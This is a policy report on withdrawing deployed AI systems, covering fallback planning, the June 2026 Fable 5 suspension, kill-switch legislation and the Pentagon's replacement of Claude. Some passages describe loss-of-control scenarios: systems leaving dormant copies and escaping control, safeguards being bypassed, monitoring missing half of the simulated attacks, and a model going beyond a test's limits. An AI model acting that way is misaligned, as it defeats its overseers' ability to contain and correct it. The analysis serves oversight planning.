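# Withdrawing deployed AI systems, and the resilience of societies that depend on them

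## What withdrawal, migration and fallback mean

Withdrawal means ending the supply or use of an AI system that is already in use, whoever makes the decision. A supplier may retire an old model, a regulator may forbid one, a scandal may make one embarrassing to use, or a customer may find that one costs more than it saves. An outage, when the supplier's computers or the network fail, has the same effect on the user while it lasts, but nobody chose it. In either case, the work that the system did still needs doing. Migration moves that work to another AI system. A fallback is a way of doing it without the AI system, usually more slowly or less well.

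For a single office, this is routine. It affects whole societies when many organisations that rely on one another hand the same kinds of work to AI systems, and the people who used to do that work retire or forget how. A government could then be technically able to switch the systems off but not dare to, because hospitals, banks and tax offices could not carry on without them.

### Four questions inside one word

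Arguments about whether a society could go back on AI tend to turn on whether its use is "reversible", and that word runs several things together. Bergen, in a study of the deep burial of radioactive waste, gave a reversible technology two conditions: someone can stop its further development and deployment, and someone can undo its undesirable outcomes. For the waste itself Bergen then rewrote the stopping condition, as a question about whether an authorised body could reasonably switch to an alternative. That makes sense for waste, which exists whatever anyone decides and has to go somewhere. It fits AI less well, since for most of the tasks that AI systems do now there is, or recently was, a way of doing them with no AI at all. So it helps to split the two conditions into four questions:

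1. Can someone stop the system?
2. Can another AI system take over its task?
3. Can people do the task without AI?
4. Can anyone restore the state of affairs that existed before the system arrived?

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a hospital's emergency department uses a triage model, which ranks arriving patients by urgency. The model is hosted, meaning that it runs on its supplier's computers and the hospital reaches it over a network. Either party can easily stop its use by closing the connection. Migrating to a rival model, if one exists, could take weeks, because somebody has to connect it to the patient records and check its rankings on the hospital's own patients. Nurses may be able to rank patients unaided, though perhaps more slowly, depending on how many of them are on shift and how recently they last did it. The hospital can't return to the department it had five years ago,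 because its most experienced triage nurses have retired, the records hold years of the model's scores, and the managers have built the rotas around the model's categories.

Some of those answers change if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone with the hardware can download its trained parameters and run it. The hospital can still switch off its own copy, but the developer cannot. A regulator trying to take the model out of use everywhere would need a recall, which means getting back or disabling copies that the developer has already delivered. The hospital, however, no longer has to worry that the supplier will end the service. Customers of a hosted model do, because the supplier can stop the model for all of them at once. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, Johnny Yu, an analyst at the market-research firm IDC, points out that a customer can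 keep copies of its prompts and outputs but still cannot generate anything new while the service is down.

Whether a firm can replace an AI model or manage without it often depends more on the alternatives available than on the model itself. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) sorts financial firms' AI dependencies by what the firm could do if it lost the AI. A dependency is "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and time. It is "degradable" if the service could switch to a reduced or non-AI path, such as a manual process or a fixed set of rules, without more disruption than the firm can tolerate. It is "irreducible" if no viable fallback exists. In Shelby's stylised examples, a customer-service chatbot is degradable as long as the firm keeps a contact centre with enough staff to take the calls, but moves closer to irreducible if the firm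 cuts the centre back to save money. A machine-learning model that monitors payments is irreducible once the firm has scrapped the rules engine it replaced. How well either system performs does not affect its classification.

A single label per dependency hides the case of a firm that might be able to switch to a rival's model in an afternoon but has no way of doing the work without AI. Such a firm can cope with the failure of one supplier but would be in trouble if they all failed at once. ITPro reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping disruptions of around two to three hours in early September 2026, so several suppliers can fail at once, though a longer outage would be more serious.

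Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that removing an AI system seldom restores the conditions that preceded it, because skills, data, working procedures, public trust and the allocation of blame have changed, and because the people the system harmed stay harmed. The best evidence comes from the Netherlands, where the tax authority used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to pick out childcare benefit claims that might be fraudulent, with dual nationality among the risk factors. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The algorithm was out of use by then, but ending its use did little to help those families. Many had fallen into debt or bankruptcy, and youth-protection services had taken children from their homes in more than 1,600 instances. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and according to government reports that year, fewer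 than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

That is one well-recorded case, and it concerns a harmful system, whereas the worry about dependence is mostly about losing a useful one. Frimpong's other example, a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned, is weaker because, as Frimpong concedes, nobody has published evidence of how Amazon hired people afterwards. The word "seldom" therefore rests largely on plausible mechanisms that few people have measured.

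Being unable to restore the old arrangement need not be a disaster, however. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a civilisation recovering from catastrophe need not reproduce today's institutions or technologies, so long as people can preserve or rebuild enough capacity for a viable future. Similarly, the hospital can manage without its old department if patients soon start seeing a doctor in roughly the right order.

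### When a loss is bearable

How soon a fallback must be working depends on the function the AI system performs. A function's tolerable outage is the longest it can be interrupted before serious harm follows. Its fallback time is the time needed to get the fallback working at sufficient capacity. In this report, an organisation or society is dependent on an AI system when losing the system would cause serious harm because no adequate fallback would be ready within the tolerable outage.

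The condition for a bearable loss follows. The fallback time has to be shorter than the tolerable outage, and the fallback has to carry the minimum load for as long as the loss lasts. In symbols, with $F$ for the fallback time, $T$ for the tolerable outage, $L$ for the length of the loss, $m$ for the minimum load and $c(t)$ for what the fallback can handle at time $t$ after the loss begins:

$$F < T \quad \text{and} \quad c(t) \ge m \ \text{ for all } t \text{ from } F \text{ to } L.$$

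(If the loss ends before $T$ runs out, the function needs no fallback at all.)

These ideas have long been used in planning computer systems. NIST, the US standards institute, published a contingency guide for federal agencies in 2010 that defines a "maximum tolerable downtime" for each process and a "recovery time objective" for each system resource behind it. The recovery time must normally be shorter than the tolerable downtime, because staff still have to work through the backlog once the system is back. Unlike the definition above, NIST's tolerable downtime is the total time that the system's owner is willing to accept. An owner may accept more downtime than is safe, as when a manager writes "eight hours" into a plan but a patient with internal bleeding cannot wait that long.

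The amount of downtime that is tolerable varies widely between functions. NIST's sample analysis, which uses invented but sensible figures, allows 72 hours for processing invoices, 36 for answering enquiries and 30 for preparing a report. The guide called for the essential functions of the US government to resume at an alternate site within 12 hours and to be sustained there for up to 30 days. The *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024), a more recent rulebook from the US emergency agency FEMA, describes a range from functions with no permissible downtime to functions that can be down for much longer.

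Suppose that the emergency department can tolerate 4 hours without a proper ranking of its patients. (All numbers here are illustrative.) It can call in extra nurses within 2 hours, and together they can assess 25 patients an hour. The department needs to assess at least 20, so it can cope at first. If the nurses can keep up that pace for six days before exhaustion and overtime limits stop them, the hospital can get through a one-day outage but not a permanent withdrawal, unless it uses those six days to hire people or migrate to another model. If the nurses instead live 6 hours away, the department will pass its 4-hour limit before they arrive.

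The same hospital can tolerate a 30-day outage in assigning codes to patient records for billing and statistics. A thousand records arrive every day, and serious trouble starts only when a record has waited more than 30 days. After losing its coding model, the hospital needs 20 days to hire and train clerks. If the clerks can handle 1,000 records a day, no record waits longer than 20 days and the hospital can do without the model indefinitely. If they can handle only 900, the queue grows. A record that arrives on day 90 waits the full 30 days, and every later one waits longer, so the hospital can bear losing the model for a few weeks but not permanently. If training a clerk takes half a year because nobody who knows the work is left to teach it, the hospital is in serious trouble after the first month. A long tolerable outage leaves time for slow remedies, but those remedies still have to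 exist. It may also make their disappearance easier to miss, because people don't rehearse for an emergency that is a month away.

The condition is harder to meet than it looks on paper, for two reasons. First, a system can fail before anyone notices. Shelby describes a credit model that keeps scoring every application on time, with normal availability measures, while its scores become less accurate because the firm's customers have changed. If a triage model failed this way, the 4 hours could run out before anyone thought to ring the nurses, so the fallback time should include the time needed to detect a failure. Second, organisations count fallbacks they do not have. In Shelby's words, "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Human oversight qualifies only if it has staff who are still competent to work without the AI system and who practise doing so.

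### Use and dependence

Nearly all the published figures on AI in the economy measure use rather than dependence. Tran (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, cites Census Bureau figures showing that 22% of US businesses used AI at the end of July 2026, up four percentage points from the start of the year. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* of September 2026.

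Estimates of AI adoption vary widely with what a survey asks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that in late 2025 about 18% of firms had adopted AI and about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. TechInformed's summary of the same Federal Reserve note adds an estimate, from a survey of executives, that 78% of the labour force works at firms that have adopted AI. Part of the gap arises because the lowest figure counts firms and the highest counts workers, so a company with ten thousand employees counts once in the first and ten thousand times in the second. The note also attributes the gap partly to differences in question wording, in how much use is needed to count, and in what respondents know.

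None of these figures measures dependence, and better wording would not change that. Judging whether a loss is bearable requires knowing each task's tolerable outage, the fallback time and the fallback's capacity, which adoption surveys don't collect. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe every Sunday is counted among the 1.2 billion but would lose little without it, while a hospital that can no longer rank its patients without a model is counted by the Census Bureau as a single business.

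Most of the available indirect evidence suggests that dependence is still uncommon in the United States. Tran reports that in a February 2026 Census Bureau survey, about half of the businesses using AI appeared not to use it for any specified task. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 alumni of the bank's training programme for small businesses, in which 18% of those who used AI had fully integrated it into their core operations. In *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed executives and found adoption "already widespread but shallow".

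The figures on jobs bear more directly on fallback. Only 4% of service firms in the New York Fed's regional survey of August 2026 reported AI-related layoffs, according to Liberty Street Economics, the bank's research blog, so most of the people who did the work before are probably still on the payroll. But the New York Fed text reproduced in Human Progress' *Regional Businesses Are Adopting AI Without Widespread Layoffs* also mentions firms that have scaled back hiring because of AI, which can shrink a human fallback even without layoffs.

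Yu's view in the ITPro article is consistent with this: AI is still usually an accelerator rather than a core component of how applications function. If so, losing it would mostly slow things down. But this is one analyst's judgement about business software, and the same article opens by describing AI as operational infrastructure for many businesses. The survey that comes closest to asking about loss also gives some evidence against Yu's view. *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (Texas Border Business, 2026) reports findings from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that 78% of small firms using AI said limits on access would slow their growth and 75% said limits would hurt their bottom line. Slower growth falls well short of serious harm, and firms have an obvious reason to tell a lobby group that they dislike restrictions. Still, it is fairly clear that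 dependence on AI is growing. In the Goldman Sachs survey, the share of AI-using businesses that apply it to financial analysis and planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026.

Sienicki and Sienicki observe that delegating work to AI systems becomes a permanent loss of human control only when no realistic way to restore that control remains. People who delegate may still keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Two claims need testing, and either could be wrong. The first is that earlier societies had fallbacks when their institutions failed, such as farming for themselves or moving to open land. The second is that societies dependent on AI may lose theirs.

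## Stopping a model that is already in use

Stopping a hosted model is technically easy, since the developer can refuse to answer requests. The harder questions are who has the right to give the order, whether the developer can cut off some users without cutting off all of them, and what happens to the products other companies have built on the model. All three questions came up in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to withdraw its newest model three days after releasing it.

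### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards and considered it a national security risk. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic apologised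 to customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, and told them that its other models would stay available.

In his blog post *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), the programmer Simon Willison recorded when he lost access to the model. He could still use it at 9:01 pm Eastern time, and he ran a script that sent it the word "hi" about once a minute. The 36th attempt, just before 9:58 pm, got a reply within four seconds. The 37th, a minute later, got an error message that recommended an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Willison therefore lost access 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived, and the change itself took about a minute at most. Anthropic presumably spent most of the intervening time working out what the order required and how to comply.

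The cut-off probably didn't happen everywhere at once, and one person's log can't show when everyone else lost access. Amazon's cloud service, which also sells access to Claude models, posted a notice at 9:26 pm Eastern time that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), an entry on an outage-tracking site, preserves the notice.

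Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own products then had to cope without it. Notion, which makes workplace software, announced at 11:04 pm that customers' automated agents set to use Fable 5 would run on Opus 4.8 instead, according to Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026). Netlify, a web-hosting company, acknowledged only at 4:25 the next morning that requests to the model were failing, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026). At GitLab, a platform for software developers, people who selected Fable 5 in the chat assistant got errors until engineers removed it from the product. The company's incident report, *Duo* (2026), advised users to choose another model by hand.

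On 26 June the government let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The episode is good evidence about stopping a deployed model but very poor evidence about dependence on one. Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but it had been public for only three days. That was too short a time for firms to dismiss the staff who had done the work before, or for anyone to forget how to do it. Opus 4.8 was still running, so most users could switch to it by changing a setting. One customer did sue the government over the suspension. But suspending every Claude model after several years of use would be a very different test.

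### The tools for a partial stop

The order applied only to foreign nationals, yet everyone lost access. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, had described ways to avoid such an outcome nearly three years earlier. They were writing when there was very little public work on what a developer should do if a model turned out to be dangerous after release, and they adapted their answer from the way cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. They sorted the available measures into five groups:

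- **Users:** block particular people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list.
- **Frequency:** cap the number of prompts, users or applications.
- **Capabilities:** filter dangerous outputs, or reduce how much text the model can take into account.
- **Uses:** forbid high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from other software.
- **Shutdown:** remove the model from the market, cut the power to its computers, destroy it, or ban its return until an independent review approves.

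A developer can combine these measures. In one of their invented scenarios, a company limits prompts per hour for everyone except emergency services, energy firms and other customers whose work is critical to safety.

In these terms, the Commerce Department ordered a restriction on users, and Anthropic carried out a full market removal because it lacked the means to do anything narrower. The return relied on narrower tools. The government approved a list of organisations for Mythos 5, and Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 that sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A developer that can sort its customers can therefore withdraw a model from some of them and keep it available to the rest. But it has to know who they are, which in this case would have meant checking the nationality of every chatbot user.

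O'Brien and colleagues also wanted developers to agree on fallbacks with safety-critical customers in advance and write them into contracts. A customer might keep access through an approved list, return to an earlier model, or switch to ordinary software or human operators. This part of the proposal matters most for customers' dependence on the model, because the developer that can stop it would share responsibility for what happens next.

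Developers and governments have since adopted parts of the idea. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that had published safety policies by December 2025. These policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe what the company will do when a model reaches one, which can include pausing its deployment. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and follow such a framework, and to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's version, which sets a 72-hour limit for reporting, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose models gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. In September 2025, a Chinese standards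 committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services, with four levels of severity and steps from preparation to recovery.

Most of this concerns planning and reporting. A developer could probably meet a 24-hour reporting deadline without knowing how a hospital would manage if it lost the model. Voluntary promises can also lapse. In May 2024, twenty companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and Zhang and colleagues report that eight of them had not done so. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause the development of new models if its safety measures were inadequate.

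Being able to cut access within a minute helps little if nobody has noticed that a stop is needed. The government told Anthropic to act, but a developer watching for misbehaviour by the model itself has to detect it first. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and missed half of them every time. Anthropic designed the attacks specially for the test, so the miss rate in ordinary use may be quite different.

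### Products, devices and downloaded copies

A company can use a hosted model without realizing it. After the suspension, National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised firms to search their internal tools, sales platforms and code-management systems for connections to either model. It also suggested checking aliases and routing rules, because some products automatically adopt a developer's latest model. A firm that had never chosen Fable 5 could therefore have been using it when access ended on Friday evening.

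Each company in the chain can stop the model for everyone further down. Anthropic can stop it for Notion, and Notion can stop it for its own customers while other firms keep using it. Which services keep running depends on what each company has prepared. Notion's agents continued because Notion moved them to another model, whereas GitLab's users had to switch models themselves.

The effect of withdrawing a model from a device depends largely on where the model runs. Suppose a hearing aid sends sound to a hosted model to be cleaned up. If the developer withdraws the model, that function fails in every hearing aid at once, unless the manufacturer has built in an alternative. If the model runs on a chip inside the hearing aid, the developer can stop supplying it to the manufacturer, but hearing aids already in use will keep working as before. The manufacturer can disable the model through a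 software update, but only in hearing aids that connect to the internet, and it would have to persuade the owners of the others to send them back. It might also hesitate, since a hearing aid with a flawed model may be better for its wearer than one with none.

An open-weight model is harder to stop than either. O'Brien and colleagues left such models out of their framework because the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" once people have the weights. The developer can delete the original download page, but anyone who has a copy can still run it without the developer's permission or an internet connection, and can upload it elsewhere. Many users also train their copies further on their own data or compress them to fit smaller machines. This produces different files, often with different names, that a search for the original would miss. A full recall would have to find these derived models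 too, and nobody keeps a complete register of them.

Governments can still forbid organisations to use a model, even if they can't retrieve every copy. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar case in China in early 2026, when central regulators restricted the deployment of the open-source agent OpenClaw at state-owned enterprises and government agencies because they were worried about data security. OpenClaw had already spread through technology companies and local governments. It is a program that uses AI models to carry out tasks, so the parallel with open weights is inexact, but the problem of control is much the same. The regulators acted on institutions they could supervise, and Zhang and colleagues mention no attempt to recover copies held by others.

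The largest models need expensive computers, and many operators rent them, so a cloud company could also close the accounts of anyone running a forbidden model. It would first have to identify the model among everything else its customers run. This method fails for models small enough to run on a laptop.

A hosted model can also become an open-weight one against its developer's wishes. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, somebody leaks the weights of one company's best model, and its users then work out how to defeat the safeguards on a second company's hosted model. The second company has to withdraw its model, while the leaked one stays in circulation. That is only a scenario, but the asymmetry in it is real: a developer can release the weights of a hosted model at any time and can't reliably take them back. (The same persistence is what makes open weights attractive as a reserve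 against the loss of a hosted model.)

### Who may order a withdrawal

The Commerce Department withdrew Fable 5 under an export law. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that nobody had previously enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

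Lawyers doubted that the law authorized the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first was a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second was a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, although the order covered foreign nationals from all countries. Both grounds apply only if using a hosted model counts as exporting it. In three opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, the bureau had consistently said that remote use of cloud software was not an export unless technology or source code was transferred.

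Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the best reply available to the government, which is that access to a model's answers may amount to access to its technology. A rival can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The essay counters that the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States expressly exclude the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. If the chance of reconstruction doesn't make sharing a program an export, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make access to a model one. Rozenshtein is somewhat more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework plausible on its face, at least for the weights. But Fable 5's weights never left Anthropic's servers,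 so controls on the weights alone would not have affected ordinary users.

The textual argument against the order looks stronger, but it did not delay the withdrawal, because Anthropic complied within hours. The customer sued eleven days later, and the government lifted the controls a week after that. A weak legal basis may shorten a withdrawal, but it does little to prevent one if the developer complies before anyone challenges the order.

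How the government reached its decision also remains disputed. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* Mythos (Nolan, 2026) cites several media reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with senior officials. S&P Global reported that the head of the bureau later told Congress the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, claimed that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model and that the company refused. Anthropic maintained that it had received only verbal evidence of a minor flaw, and that other public models could already do what worried the government. Relations were already poor because the Pentagon had removed Anthropic as a supplier. Even so, Anthropic agrees that the government should be able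 to block unsafe models, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give the government a more explicit power to stop a model in use. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, after reports that an OpenAI model had gone beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, the bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million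 a year from a model that took more than $100 million of computing to train, and defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill's trigger is much narrower than the one the Commerce Department relied on in June. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* explains that the government could act after a covered incident, such as a loss of control over a system or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Anthropic says Fable 5 had harmed nobody, so the June order would probably have failed that test. The duty to keep a working off switch is much easier to meet for hosted models. It is hard to see how a developer could meet it for an open-weight model after the first download.

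### When regaining control is costly or impossible

All of this assumes that a system stops when its operators turn it off, but researchers who study loss of control also consider cases in which it doesn't. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, starts from the definition in that year's International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher's emergency plan separates these two cases. If regaining control is still possible, governments need a way to contain the system, remove the threat and recover. If it is impossible, no response can help, so the only useful work is preventing such a situation beforehand.

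Containment here means taking away what the system runs on. The mildest measures isolate particular systems. Stronger ones shut down networks or deny the system computing power, and the most extreme cut electricity and industrial production, even though this would itself be a catastrophe. Removing the threat comes next, because a hostile system could leave dormant copies on other devices and start again once the power returned. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, instead rank scenarios by how much harm they do and how hard they are to interrupt, from deviations that are relatively easy to contain up to human extinction. No case of the worst kind has happened, so both schemes are better as lists of things to prepare than as estimates of risk.

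Gruetzemacher's scheme also lists dependence among the accidental ways to lose control. A society may rely on AI systems for so long that it loses survival skills or can't collectively decide to switch them off. The scheme classes this case as costly. As for other accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic interruptions that take effect and reset quickly, like a halt in stock trading.

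That remedy seems a poor fit for dependence. A trading halt works because the trading itself is the danger and investors can go an hour without it. In a dependent society, the AI system may be working well, and the harm would come from interrupting it. If a tax office has lost everyone who could assess a return by hand, an hour's halt won't bring them back, and a year's halt would mean a year of missing revenue. Regaining control then depends less on the switch than on getting a fallback working before the outage becomes intolerable. Gruetzemacher's other recommendation, to make food, medicine and power supplies more resilient in advance, suits the problem better. Officials will also be readier to order a shutdown if they expect the damage to be manageable.

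### What a withdrawal leaves behind

Even a complete withdrawal stops only new outputs. The code that Fable 5 wrote between 9 and 12 June kept working in the programs people had added it to. Nor did the withdrawal undo what people had already done on the model's advice, just as the Dutch families still had their debts after the tax authority stopped using its algorithm. Records also remain. Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, longer than the 19 days the model was unavailable.

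Developers can also use a model's outputs to train its replacement or a rival model. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' capabilities by systematically questioning them. If a rival trains a new model on the answers, some of the withdrawn model's capabilities survive in a system that the original developer doesn't control. So a regulator who withdraws a model because of a flaw in its outputs would need to ask which other models were trained on them, and the developers themselves may not know.

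How much these remnants matter depends on why the model was withdrawn. If it was withdrawn over cost or a legal dispute, people can keep the code it wrote. If it had been inserting errors, someone has to find and check everything it wrote, which could take far longer than switching it off. A firm that kept no record of which model wrote what would have to check all its code.

### Undoing a withdrawal

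A withdrawal can be a mistake, so it matters whether it can be reversed. Restoring Fable 5 was fairly easy because Anthropic still had the weights, the computers and the staff who knew how to run the model. But the restored service had a new filter, which blocked more harmless requests during routine programming than the old one had. Restoring access through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft also needed separate work, which Anthropic promised to finish as quickly as possible. GitLab had removed the model from its product and would have had to add it again.

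Some forms of shutdown are much harder to reverse than others. Cutting the power leaves the weights on disk, but decommissioning, in O'Brien and colleagues' list, can include destroying the model and everything associated with it. The developer would then have to train a new model at great expense and could not expect it to behave identically. For a system that many organisations depend on, this is a strong reason to suspend first and destroy later, if at all. The AI Kill Switch Act takes a similar approach, since it would require a company that receives a shutdown order to preserve the model's weights and operating records, according to a summary by PolicyRisk.

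Keeping the weights creates a security risk, since somebody could steal them or restart a dangerous model too soon. Restoring a model after five years in storage would also require compatible hardware and software, and its customers would have to reconnect it to systems that had since changed. Its knowledge of the world would be five years out of date. An organisation that needs the model back within its tolerable outage therefore needs a copy that someone has kept in working order and tested recently.

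## Replacing one AI system with another

If a withdrawn model isn't coming back soon, the organisations that used it can move its work to another model. That was easy with Fable 5 because nobody had been using it for more than three days. A model that an organisation has used for years is harder to replace, mostly because of what people have built around it.

### What has to move

Changing the model itself is quick. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that it takes minutes on a classified military network. Adapting what was built around the model takes longer. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the parts of a programming team's setup that may work with only one supplier's model: prompts, project rules, tools, tests, memory and agent workflows. A hospital or a ministry would also have to account for its data connections, security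 certificates and staff habits.

Prompts, the written instructions that set the model its task, are easy to copy, but staff have usually adjusted the wording to suit the old model, and a new one may respond to it differently. Suppose the emergency department's old triage model tended to underrate chest pain in younger patients, so somebody added a sentence to the prompt to correct for it. A new model without that tendency might put every young patient with chest pain at the front of the queue. To find out, the hospital would have to run the new model on sample patients. It can reuse its old test cases if nurses supplied the right answers, but if it saved the old model's rankings as the right answers, the tests will count every improvement on them as a mistake.

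An automated workflow runs several prompts in sequence, each using the output of the one before, so a new model can break it just by formatting its answers differently. Agents, in which a model chooses the steps itself and operates other software, also need connections to the organisation's data, and many keep a memory of earlier tasks. An engineer can copy that memory in minutes if it is stored as text files on the organisation's own computers, but if the supplier holds it and offers no way to export it, the new agent starts without it. Software for searching archives often converts each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that it can find documents with similar meanings. Embeddings from different models aren't comparable, so an organisation that changes its embedding model has to convert its whole archive again. For a small office, all this work probably takes days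 or weeks.

Any system that replaces Claude on a classified network must first pass a strict security certification, which can take months even when the engineering is easy. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office on such a network "takes months and months and months". Some of the review presumably has to wait until engineers have finished rebuilding the system.

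Staff habits are also slow to change. People who have used a model for months know which of its answers to check. Kahn expects them to keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement makes different ones, and worries that they may trust the replacement too much for a time. The heaviest users have the most to relearn because they built the most elaborate workflows. So staff can produce worse work with a new model at first, even if it beats the old one on every test.

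### The order to remove Claude

The US Defense Department had to move all of these things in 2026. Claude had been in government use since 2024 and was the first advanced model on the department's classified networks. The department used it there mainly to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the department six months to stop using Claude. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American forces used Claude in the war.

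Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which no government had done to an American company before. Some sources date this to 3 March and others to 5 March, probably because they refer to different steps. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* dates Hegseth's determination to 3 March, and the department appears to have notified the company on 5 March.

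On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed a memo that gave commanders 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had to stop using the products in their Pentagon work by the same deadline. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and she would consider them only for mission-critical activities "where no viable alternative exists". Any unit that asked for an exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

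That exemption comes close to this report's definition of dependence. Franklin Turner, a lawyer who advises on government contracts, expected a flurry of requests and doubted that most contractors could certify that they had removed Anthropic from their whole supply chain. Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon* (2026) gives the example of a contractor that can't tell whether its software contains open-source code from Anthropic.

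### Resistance in the first weeks

Reuters spoke to Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors in March. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, at least twice the time Davies had allowed. An official said that staff were already, in some cases, using tools such as Microsoft Excel to search large datasets by hand, which they had previously asked Claude to do.

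Maven Smart System, the software the military uses to organise intelligence and choose targets, posed a larger problem. Palantir, which runs it, had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows. A source said that Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of the software. Developers elsewhere in the department complained that they would lose agents they had built to search vast amounts of data.

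Some staff deliberately delayed the switch. One Pentagon technologist said colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create new workflows, which added to the number they would later have to move. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Contractors faced a similar choice between moving fully to a rival and keeping the ability to switch back quickly.

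Such delay can be rational, because if the two sides had settled in August, the offices that had done the least work would have wasted the least effort. People will therefore take longer to carry out an order they expect the government to reverse, and the tools will be harder to remove by the time everyone believes the order will stand. A reversal is still possible. In August a California court ruled for Anthropic over one designation, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld another. Anthropic has challenged the September ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

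### How the migration ended

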